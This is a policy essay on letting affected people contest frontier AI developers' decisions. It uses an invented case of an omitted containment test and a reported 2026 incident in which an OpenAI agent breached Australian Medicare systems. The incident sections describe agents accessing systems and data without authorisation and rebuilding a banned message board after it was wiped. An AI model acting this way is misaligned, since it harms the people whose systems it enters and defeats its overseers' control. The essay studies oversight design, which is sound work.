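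Unless developers and regulators have a **duty to answer with reasons by a deadline**, they can defeat a complaint by ignoring it. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose that a concern go first to a named senior person at the company, then to its board, then to an independent body, with a time limit at each stage. If a deadline passes without an answer, the complaint should move to the next stage automatically. A challenger who is told why it lost can correct a factual mistake or drop a bad case.

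**The developer must neither appoint nor pay the decision-maker**. Otherwise, someone who rules against the company may lose their job. Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest asking who can fire the supervisor and who pays the pension. They propose a body to judge developers' answers about control. Its members would serve fixed three-year terms, and only a majority of the other members could remove one. Developers and investors would pay into a common fund, with no contributor providing more than 20%. This cap would prevent one company from defunding the body, but not several acting together. A levy required by law would be safer.

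The decision-maker would also need the waiting period that Brundage and colleagues propose for auditors, because many people who can judge a frontier model have worked for a developer or hope to.

Challengers can also win too late, so the decision-maker needs the **power to suspend an action during the review**. Rosenbacke and colleagues would restrict this power to a short published list of actions, such as starting a very large training run, releasing a highly capable model or letting agents operate outside a test environment. The first suspension would be brief, only an independent body could extend it, and the developer would have a fast appeal.

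A **remedy** ensures that a successful challenge changes something. Pi and Proctor list the forms recognised in international human rights law: restoring people to their earlier position, compensation, rehabilitation, satisfaction (such as an apology) and guarantees that the harm will not happen again. A hospital hacked by an AI agent might want the cost of its repairs, a full account of what the agent did and an end to the kind of test that caused the intrusion. Compensation alone may leave the cause of the harm in place. The Dutch government, with the help of an algorithm, wrongly accused families of benefits fraud. It paid them €30,000 each, but the payments could not correct the bias in such systems.

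**Protection from retaliation** has to cover more than employees. A developer can cut off an evaluator's access or withdraw the model that a start-up's product runs on. When Reddit's volunteer moderators closed their forums in protest at new fees, the company removed some of them as moderators. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose letting only the supervisor see the names of internal critics, so that junior staff can object safely. An outside organisation usually cannot stay anonymous, so the law would have to forbid developers from cutting off its access or service because it complained.

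Without **funding for challengers**, only rich organisations can use the right to bring a challenge. Cohen and Suzor mention lack of money and technical expertise as common barriers for public-interest groups. A developer that loses could pay the challenger's costs, as polluters do in American citizen suits. But that money comes only at the end of a case, and a patients' association needs an expert at the start. A public fund could pay for a first opinion on whether the evidence is worth pursuing.

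The last feature is a rule that **the developer cannot end the oversight arrangement alone**. Otherwise, a developer facing a halt to its work could withdraw from a contract, restructure itself or move the work to another country. A contract could at least require pending cases to continue after the developer leaves. Cloud providers, insurers and investors could also refuse to deal with a developer that had no supervisor, though Rosenbacke and colleagues expect this to constrain only companies that are willing to be supervised.

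Counting how many of the nine features an arrangement has is a poor way to rate it. A developer could offer standing, records, reasoned answers and generous funding, and still do as it liked if nobody could suspend a release or order a remedy.

### An invented case: the thirteenth test

Larkfield, an invented developer, plans to release a model for managing companies' computer systems. Three weeks before the release, it publishes a risk report describing twelve safety tests, all of which the model passed. The report omits a thirteenth test, in which the model broke out of its test environment in 4 of 100 attempts. The head of the testing team believed that a fault in the environment caused the failures, and may be right. An association of hospitals is worried because other companies' agents have broken into some of its members' systems.

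#### A contract with an evaluator

Larkfield has given an outside evaluator broad access by contract. The evaluator finds the thirteenth test in the company's logs and asks about it. Larkfield says the environment was faulty. The evaluator isn't convinced and publishes its doubts, although Larkfield redacts the details of how the model escaped.

This helps the hospitals, which can now put off buying the product. But Larkfield releases the model on schedule, and the model can still reach hospitals that never bought it. The association has no right to ask the evaluator anything. If the contract had covered only other kinds of test, or had expired a month earlier, the evaluator would not have found the omission. Even METR's agreement with Anthropic, which gives METR unusually wide access and freedom to publish, does not let it stop a release.

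#### An audit that only a regulator can enforce

Suppose the law requires an annual audit. Larkfield must show the auditor its tests, and the auditor must report any omission to a regulator, which can order a correction and impose a fine. Formally, the regulator has far more power than the evaluator.

However, the auditor arrives eight months after the release. The regulator is busy with a larger case and puts the report aside. The hospitals don't know the report exists, and even if they did, they could not make the regulator decide what to do about it.

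#### A right of challenge

Finally, suppose affected groups can bring a case themselves, and developers must publish an index of all their safety tests, including those whose details are confidential. A public fund pays for the association to hire an expert, who notices that the index lists thirteen tests but the report lists only twelve.

The association requests the missing record on day 3, and Larkfield must answer by day 10. Larkfield sends a note from the head of testing about the faulty environment, but no evidence that anyone repaired the environment and reran the test. The association files a challenge on day 12. An independent reviewer blocks the release for 14 days and tells Larkfield to repeat the test.

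If the model stays inside the repaired environment in all 100 attempts, Larkfield corrects its report and releases the model on day 26, five days late. If the model escapes again, the reviewer can block the release until Larkfield fixes the problem. The hospitals do not have to prove that anyone lied, and Larkfield gets a chance to show that its engineer was right.

The procedure would still fail if Larkfield had also left the test out of the index. The hospitals would then depend on an employee, an evaluator or an auditor to reveal the test. Combining the three arrangements would therefore make sense, for example by requiring auditors to tell affected groups when they find an omission. The table shows where each arrangement could fail on its own.

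| Feature | Contract with an evaluator | Audit enforced only by a regulator | Right of challenge held by affected groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standing | The hospitals are not parties to the contract | Only the regulator can act | Larkfield may argue that the hospitals face no specific risk |
| Records | The contract may not cover the test | The auditor sees the test, but the hospitals do not | The index may omit the test too |
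| Reasons by a deadline | Larkfield owes the hospitals no answer | The regulator owes the hospitals no answer | Larkfield may send a vague answer on the last day |
| Independent decision-maker | Larkfield makes the decision | The regulator may give way to political pressure | The reviewer may lack the expertise to judge the evidence |
| Suspension | The evaluator cannot order one | The audit may come after the release | The 14 days may be too short for a proper test |
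| Remedy | The evaluator can only publish | The regulator may settle for a small fine | The reviewer may correct the report but leave the model as it is |
| Protection from retaliation | Larkfield may choose another evaluator next time | The auditor may fear losing a client | Hospitals may fear losing a supplier |
| Funding | The evaluator may run out of donations | The regulator may have too few staff | The public fund may be too small |
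| No exit for the developer | Larkfield can let the contract expire | Legislators can repeal the law | Legislators can repeal the law, and Larkfield may move the work abroad |

### What a right of challenge would cost

Larkfield's five-day delay has a drawback. If the model could also find and repair security holes, hospitals that wanted to use it would remain exposed for longer. A series of challenges could delay a release for months. Legislators could limit such delays by requiring a high threshold for suspension, such as specific evidence of serious danger, and setting time limits for every stage. Credit card companies have worked under such time limits for decades, but a billing dispute is much simpler than a dispute about a frontier model.

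The events before the attack on Hugging Face suggest that two weeks may not be enough for an outside review. According to Rosenbacke and colleagues, who draw on a brief by a United Nations scientific panel, OpenAI's engineers noticed some of their agents' unauthorised traffic in May 2026. Although they had full access to their own systems, they did not understand its wider significance until an audit in July. Nobody has tried an outside review of a frontier release with a binding deadline, so any time limit would at first be a guess. The law could let the reviewer extend the deadline once for stated reasons, which would be better than forcing a premature decision.

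Rivals may also use challenges as a tactic. A developer that was losing customers could pay a friendly group to delay a competitor's launch. American copyright law similarly encourages websites to remove material quickly after a notice of infringement, and some businesses have sent false notices to get competitors' pages taken down. Challengers to AI developers should therefore have to disclose who funds them, and pay costs if they act in bad faith.

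Triage would also help. A small team could sort the challenges within a few days, reject the weakest and pass the most urgent to the reviewer. Courts and ombudsmen do this routinely, but nobody has tested it on challenges to frontier releases, where it may be hard to tell a trivial fault from a serious one that quickly. A rival's complaint may be correct, since few outsiders understand a model better than a competing laboratory does. The team could accept a rival's evidence without giving the rival any power to suspend the release.

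Well-funded groups are likely to make more use of the right than the people who need it most. An association of large hospitals can afford lawyers that a village clinic abroad cannot. Cohen and Suzor point to the bodies that set technical standards, where industry has long dominated and outsiders must learn unfamiliar rules before they have any influence. They suggest letting members compete for the chair and publish dissenting opinions. The largest developers can also bear the fixed costs of oversight most easily. Smaller companies would need lighter duties or shared services if their models posed less risk.

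**Representative bodies** could bring cases for people who cannot afford to, but they may neglect some of those people or become too close to the developer. Cohen and Suzor discuss this problem for organisations that would manage people's data and negotiate with AI companies on their behalf. If such an organisation refused to enforce its contract, the people whose data it managed could bring the claim themselves. The same safeguard would suit a body representing people at risk from frontier models. Representation can work when members know each other's interests and can vote their leaders out, as in unions, but it is untested for a population as scattered as the potential victims of a frontier model.

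The other danger is that a developer welcomes every challenge, publishes a polite reply and changes nothing. Activists are understandably wary of such "consultation theatre" and should remain free to protest instead of taking part. Publishing how many decisions changed after a challenge would make an empty procedure easier to recognise. But developers could improve that number by making trivial changes, so the independent body should define what counts as a change and check a sample. Rosenbacke and colleagues expect companies to start gaming such figures as soon as the figures matter.

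They also suggest that their proposed body should dissolve if no developer or investor has taken part after two years. That is sensible for a voluntary body, which would have nothing to do without participants. A right of challenge should have no such clause, because developers could use it to abolish the right by refusing to take part.

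## Can affected people check harms that are secret, worldwide or irreversible?

The hospitals that challenged Larkfield were lucky that they could see from an index that a test was missing, that the company had to obey the reviewer, and that a short delay was enough to prevent the harm they feared. People at risk from a real frontier model may have no right to see the evidence, may live in a country where the developer has no assets, or may face a harm that nobody can undo.

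### Secrets and embarrassments

A hospital doesn't build models, so it can usually read a developer's trade secrets without hurting the company, provided it keeps them to itself. Security-sensitive findings need stricter handling. If a test shows exactly how to make a model help with a biological weapon, somebody could steal the results even from an honest hospital, and every extra copy adds to that risk. Other records are merely embarrassing, such as an email in which a manager dismisses a warning. Releasing them may damage the company's reputation, but that is no reason to keep them from people the company has harmed.

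Whoever holds a document that is only partly sensitive has an incentive to treat all of it as sensitive. In 1948 an American B-29 bomber crashed in Georgia while testing secret electronic equipment. The widows of three civilians on board sued the government and asked for the accident report. The Air Force refused, citing military secrets, and in 1953 the Supreme Court upheld the refusal without reading the report. In 2000 the daughter of one of the dead men found a declassified copy. It described an engine fire and missing heat shields but revealed very little about the secret equipment. An appeal court later rejected the families' claim that the government had deceived the Supreme Court, because even facts about the bomber might have been sensitive in 1953. A judge who had read the report at the time could have decided how much of it the widows might safely see.

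### How a challenge can proceed on closed evidence

In American trade-secret disputes, a judge can let each side's lawyers and outside experts read documents that their clients aren't allowed to see. But the client is often the person most likely to notice what is wrong. For example, a hospital's network engineer might recognise an address in a developer's logs that means nothing to a lawyer.

Judges can also read documents in private. Since 1974, American judges have had clear authority to do this when a federal agency refuses a freedom of information request, even if the documents are classified. The agency usually has to list what it is withholding and give its reasons, which the applicant can dispute. But the judge hears only the agency's explanation of what the documents mean, and judges tend to defer to officials on national security.

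Under a 1997 British law on national security deportations, a security-cleared barrister called a special advocate can read the secret evidence and contest it on behalf of the person facing deportation, who cannot attend the closed hearing. After reading the evidence, the advocate generally cannot discuss the case with that person without permission. An advocate may read that the person attended a certain meeting, for example, but be unable to ask him where he was that day. In 2009 Britain's highest court ruled that terrorism suspects under control orders, which restricted their movements, must be told enough about the allegations to give their advocates useful instructions.

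A summary can sometimes replace the evidence. American criminal courts let prosecutors substitute a summary for classified documents, but only if the defendant can mount substantially as good a defense with the summary as with the documents.

A reviewer of frontier models could combine these methods. If a model failed a weapons test, an advocate who understood biology would examine the result, and the hospitals would receive a summary of how badly the model had failed. Details that might help an attacker would stay secret. METR has a slightly similar role at Anthropic, since it can say publicly whether a redaction was justified, but it does not represent anyone with a complaint.

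Under any of these procedures, the hospitals could not correct a mistake in evidence they had never seen, and if they lost, they might never learn exactly why. They would also have to trust an advocate they could not properly supervise. It is reasonable to accept these disadvantages to keep weapon instructions secret, but not to save a manager from embarrassment.

### The Medicare breach

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government website. OpenAI had asked the agent to research medical spending and was running it without the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. Early on 19 June, Australian time, the agent tried to get non-public data from a federal health institute but failed. It then entered a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved non-public data, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare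 breach* (2026). OpenAI found no sign that the agent had opened patients' records.

OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August, after reviewing billions of agent runs. On 10 September it emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, at an address meant for tips from the public. Staff did not see the email for almost 36 hours, and the prime minister's office heard of it after nine days. Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, had met Sam Altman about a week before the government received formal notice, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*.

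Services Australia confirmed the security hole itself, but it learned of the breach only because OpenAI told it. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, later agreed that the breach "might not have been discovered" without the company's email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. In that email, OpenAI said it had found no evidence that credentials were accessed, but Dinheiro Vivo's *OpenAI reconhece erros na resposta à infiltração no sistema de saúde australiano* later reported that the agent had read some. Further investigation may explain the difference.

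Kwon apologised to a parliamentary committee in Sydney on 6 October. Altman declined to appear, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches*. Kwon said OpenAI had delayed because it wanted more facts, and now understood it should share even partial information. He described its earlier approach as an attempt to find a standard "to apply to our voluntary actions" (quoted in KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*).

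### What Australia could compel

Computertrends' *Austrálie zpřísňuje dohled nad umělou inteligencí po průniku agenta OpenAI* explains that developers alone decided whether to disclose such incidents, so "voluntary" was accurate. Australia could ask OpenAI to explain what happened, but it had no rule requiring an explanation by a deadline. The committee would also have struggled to enforce a summons against Altman while he stayed in the United States.

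Most of the evidence was on OpenAI's computers. By October the company had notified more than 100 organisations and was spending more than $500,000 a day to have AI models search about 50 petabytes of data for similar incidents, a search that no victim could repeat.

Australia's criminal laws against unauthorised access to restricted data suit human hackers better than AI agents. The lawyer Blaine Hattie told Information Age (*Experts say OpenAI should be charged for Medicare attack*, 2026) that an agent cannot legally have intentions or knowledge. A prosecutor would have to attribute these to the company, which is very difficult if nobody directed or foresaw what the agent did.

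Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said in September that there would "obviously be legal consequences". By November the federal police had not opened an investigation, because nobody had formally reported a crime. The government, as the victim, could have reported one. Prosecutors might well have failed, but police could at least have sought records that a parliamentary committee could only request.

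Parliament had more success with its own ministers. On 23 November, after Senator Fatima Payman requested them, the government released almost 100 pages of emails and text messages, which showed much of the timeline.

On 10 November the Australian government accepted all 18 recommendations of an internal review. It planned a new safety regulator and a duty to report hacks, according to Stanciuc's *Australia plans AI safety regulator after OpenAI agent breach* (2026). But the review only recommended that ministers "consider" making reporting mandatory (Bot Mutiny, *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach*, 2026). The published document creates no new duty and sets no start date (EconoTimes, *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks*, 2026). The government plans to introduce legislation in 2027.

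The government did not publish the full review, and Albanese suggested this was for national security reasons. Marles told reporters that the review "makes clear that we have really good cybersecurity protections", according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). He may be right, but Australians could not check. A judge or special advocate could have checked whether the unpublished pages supported him without revealing them to hackers.

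### Bargaining from weakness

Australia has some leverage because developers want things from it, including data centre sites and changes to copyright law. On 12 October the parliamentary committee recommended placing independent experts inside leading AI companies. It also wanted security agencies to get early access to new models as a condition of letting companies train them in Australia, according to Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026). Some government agencies had already argued that local training would bring "access and influence".

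That bargain has risks for the public. A government that has attracted billions of dollars in data centres may hesitate to drive their owners away, and ordinary Australians would learn nothing from security agencies getting early access. Rosenbacke and colleagues point out that governments regulate companies on which they may depend for their own operations, investment or taxes. A poorer country with few customers and no data centres to offer is in an even weaker position. Its citizens have less power than their government, because they depend on it to take up their complaint and bargain with the company.

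Australians had only weak bargaining power, because OpenAI could have refused most of what Australia asked for, but they got better treatment by objecting loudly. OpenAI apologised, sent a senior executive across the Pacific and said it would support mandatory reporting. It also alerted New South Wales within 48 hours of finding that an agent had broken into a state government system.

### Clearview's unpaid fines

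Fines are a weaker threat to a company that keeps its assets abroad. Clearview AI, an American facial recognition company, says it has collected more than 60 billion images, which police forces can search to identify people. France, Greece, Italy and the Netherlands have fined it for breaching data protection law. The Austrian privacy group noyb says Clearview has not paid these fines, according to TRT World's *Austria becomes latest battleground against Clearview AI*. *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* attributes the non-payment to Clearview's lack of an office or assets in the EU. Clearview also has not appointed the EU representative that the law requires, according to Lupa.cz's *60 miliard tváří*.

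TRT World's *Dutch watchdog levies fine on Clearview over 'illegal database' of faces* reports that Clearview did not object to the Dutch regulator's $33.7 million fine and so lost its right to appeal. The regulator could still warn Dutch organisations not to use Clearview's services. In the United States, Clearview settled a class action over the same database for what lawyers valued at more than $50 million. The company had little cash, so it gave the claimants a stake in the business.

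Clearview has fought harder in Britain, where it faces a £7.5 million fine and an order to delete data. It told the court that the deletion order could end its business (Burt, 2026, *Clearview AI spars with UK ICO over facial recognition as monitoring*). The company argues that British data law does not cover a service it sells only to foreign law enforcement. The campaign group Privacy International replied that serving foreign police creates no exemption (Rijo, 2026, *Clearview AI faces Court of Appeal test of 7.5m pound UK fine*). The Court of Appeal set aside three days in October 2026 for the case.

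In Austria, noyb has filed a criminal complaint that could make Clearview's executives personally liable, with prison a possible penalty. Executives who want to visit Europe may care more about that risk than about a fine the company can ignore.

Frontier developers are easier to reach, because most have offices and paying customers in Europe. Collecting a fine from them can still take years. Ireland's regulator has imposed about €4.5 billion in data protection fines, but companies have paid barely €20 million. A court must confirm each fine before the company has to pay it (The Irish Times, *Why it may take years for Google to pay*, 2026).

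Victims can sometimes collect money from a foreign developer when a regulator cannot. Courts rarely collect another country's fines, but many will enforce a foreign judgement that awards money to a private party. California's statute on foreign judgements covers such awards but excludes fines and penalties. An Australian hospital that won damages against OpenAI in Sydney might therefore be able to collect them in San Francisco, where an Australian regulator could not collect a fine. This is a good reason to give victims their own right to sue as well as creating a regulator.

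States can also agree in advance to let each other inspect. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, lets any member demand a short-notice inspection of a suspicious site in another member's territory. The suspected state has no right to refuse, although a large majority of the treaty's executive council can block the inspection within twelve hours. No member requested such an inspection in the treaty's first 25 years, presumably in part because accusing another government damages relations. A similar treaty on AI would let governments check developers abroad, but people at risk would have to persuade their own government to start a dispute with another.

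### When no remedy can follow

If a frontier model helped someone start a pandemic, or permanently escaped human control, a court could not bring back the dead, the developer could not pay for the damage, and in the worst case no courts would be left. Accountability in Bovens's sense comes after the fact, so one could conclude that it is the wrong tool for the gravest dangers of AI, however well legislators design it.

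Fear of punishment can still prevent many harms, but it stops growing once the damage exceeds the value of everything a company owns. Killing a million people would cost the company no more than a smaller disaster that bankrupted it. Executives may also think a disaster is very unlikely, or that a rival will cause it if they do not.

Deterrence therefore works better if the law punishes carelessness that has caused little or no harm. The Medicare breach did minor damage, but a similar mistake involving a hospital's live systems could kill people. The legal scholar Gabriel Weil has proposed adding punitive damages in cases of modest harm when the developer's conduct also risked a catastrophe too large to compensate. The developer would then pay for some of that risk before a catastrophe could bankrupt it or destroy the courts.

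The Australian review suggested considering a "failure to prevent" offence, under which a company would be guilty if its model did harm and it had not taken reasonable steps to prevent it. Australia has had a similar offence for foreign bribery since 2024. This would partly solve the problem Hattie described, because prosecutors could examine the company's precautions instead of its intent. The AI researcher Toby Walsh wants executives to be criminally liable too, because he thinks it is almost impossible to fine such wealthy companies enough.

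Severe penalties for near misses could encourage companies to hide them. The review therefore also suggested protecting developers that disclose incidents promptly. This could work if the protection covered only the disclosure, so that reporting an incident quickly didn't excuse the carelessness behind it.

#### Contesting the risk itself

People could also challenge a developer for exposing them to a risk, before any harm occurs. American nuclear law allows something close to this. If a reactor licence may affect someone's interests, they can ask for a hearing before the regulator grants it. People who live within about 50 miles of the reactor usually have standing without showing that an accident is likely.

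Nobody can draw such a circle around a frontier model. The law also cannot forbid every risk that one person imposes on another. Drivers endanger each other, but most of them benefit from the roads and impose similar risks in return. A hospital may benefit from research that OpenAI's models make possible, but it does not endanger OpenAI in the way that OpenAI's agents could endanger it.

A reviewer would have to ask whether a risk is serious and whether the developer could reasonably reduce it. That does not always require estimating the chance of catastrophe, which experts dispute. To prevent hacks like the Medicare breach, Walsh suggests disconnecting the computer that runs the agent from the internet. A reviewer could require this for a dangerous test without knowing whether the chance of disaster was one in a hundred or one in a million.

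#### Stopping in time

Someone has to stop an irreversible decision before it takes effect, and the Medicare breach shows how early they may need to act. Nobody could have ordered the agent to stop on the morning of 19 June, because nobody knew what it was doing. The time to intervene was before the test, when someone could have asked why an agent without the usual safeguards had internet access.

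OpenAI now monitors training in real time and has an alarm for unauthorised internet use, which makes later intervention possible. But the alarm has to detect the problem, and a legal power to stop a model is useful only if engineers can carry out the order. After OpenAI wiped the message board that its agents had been using without permission, the agents built another within days of the evaluations restarting.

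Some stops should be automatic. Stock exchanges halt trading when prices fall by a preset amount, so nobody has to debate the decision during a panic. A developer's rules could similarly require a test to end as soon as an agent reaches any outside system. People could then discuss whether it is safe to resume.

### Who should hold the power to stop?

In some workplaces, affected people have the power to stop dangerous work. Under Australia's model safety law, workers elect health and safety representatives. Once trained, a representative can direct colleagues to stop work that exposes them to a serious and immediate risk. If the employer disagrees, an inspector can help settle the dispute.

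This works because the representatives are present, understand the hazard and answer to the people in danger. The potential victims of a frontier model are scattered across the world and cannot see a training run. If each of them had a veto, at least one would block any given model, and a vote would take longer than the emergency. Many would also vote to continue, so even the nonprofits that asked a court to freeze development cannot claim to speak for everyone at risk.

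Affected people need a body that can act quickly for them, and a public authority is the best candidate. Since 1974, British workplace inspectors have been able to immediately prohibit an activity that risks serious injury, and the company must normally obey while it appeals. An AI authority could likewise halt a dangerous test within hours, while a two-week suspension pending review would suit a planned release. Speed matters because AI has cut the time between finding a security hole and exploiting it from about two and a half years to about ten hours, according to Tony Burke, Australia's home affairs minister. An authority could also employ permanent staff with security clearance, which a coalition of patients could not easily do.

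One could go further and leave the whole matter to experts, because any outsider who sees a dangerous finding might leak it, and an ill-informed challenge could delay a safety improvement. Experts can also see dangers that the public cannot. In 1960 Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the American drug regulator, refused to approve thalidomide because she thought the evidence of its safety was inadequate. The drug caused severe birth defects in thousands of babies in other countries. Pregnant women could not have demanded that she intervene, because they did not know about the danger.

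Kelsey's case strongly supports giving experts the power to say no, but it doesn't support exempting them from challenge. If nobody can challenge an official who oversees a developer, people at risk depend on the official's goodwill instead of the developer's. Officials also have their own interests. The agencies that want "access and influence" over frontier models might be reluctant to halt a model they hoped to use.

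The US Atomic Energy Commission had plenty of experts, but it was responsible for both promoting and regulating nuclear power. In 1971 a citizens' group opposed to a reactor at Calvert Cliffs, Maryland, persuaded an appeal court that the commission was neglecting its legal duty to consider environmental effects. The commission had to rewrite its rules, and Congress split its two roles between different agencies in 1974. A drawback of the ruling was that it delayed reactor licences around the country.

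An AI authority could issue emergency orders without prior approval, but they would lapse after a few days unless an independent judge confirmed them. This would protect developers from needless stops. Affected people could ask the authority to halt a particular activity and go to the same judge if it refused. A special advocate would examine any secret evidence. The judge might still rule too late in a fast emergency, so the right to ask would be most useful before a dangerous test or release begins.

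People abroad would also need this right, since a training run in Texas can put people in Sydney at risk. A 1974 convention between Denmark, Finland, Norway and Sweden is a small precedent. It lets people in each country challenge a polluting activity in another before that country's courts or authorities, on the same terms as its own residents. They can object to the activity going ahead before any damage occurs. But those four countries are neighbours with similar legal systems, while the United States would be opening its authorities to complaints from the whole world.
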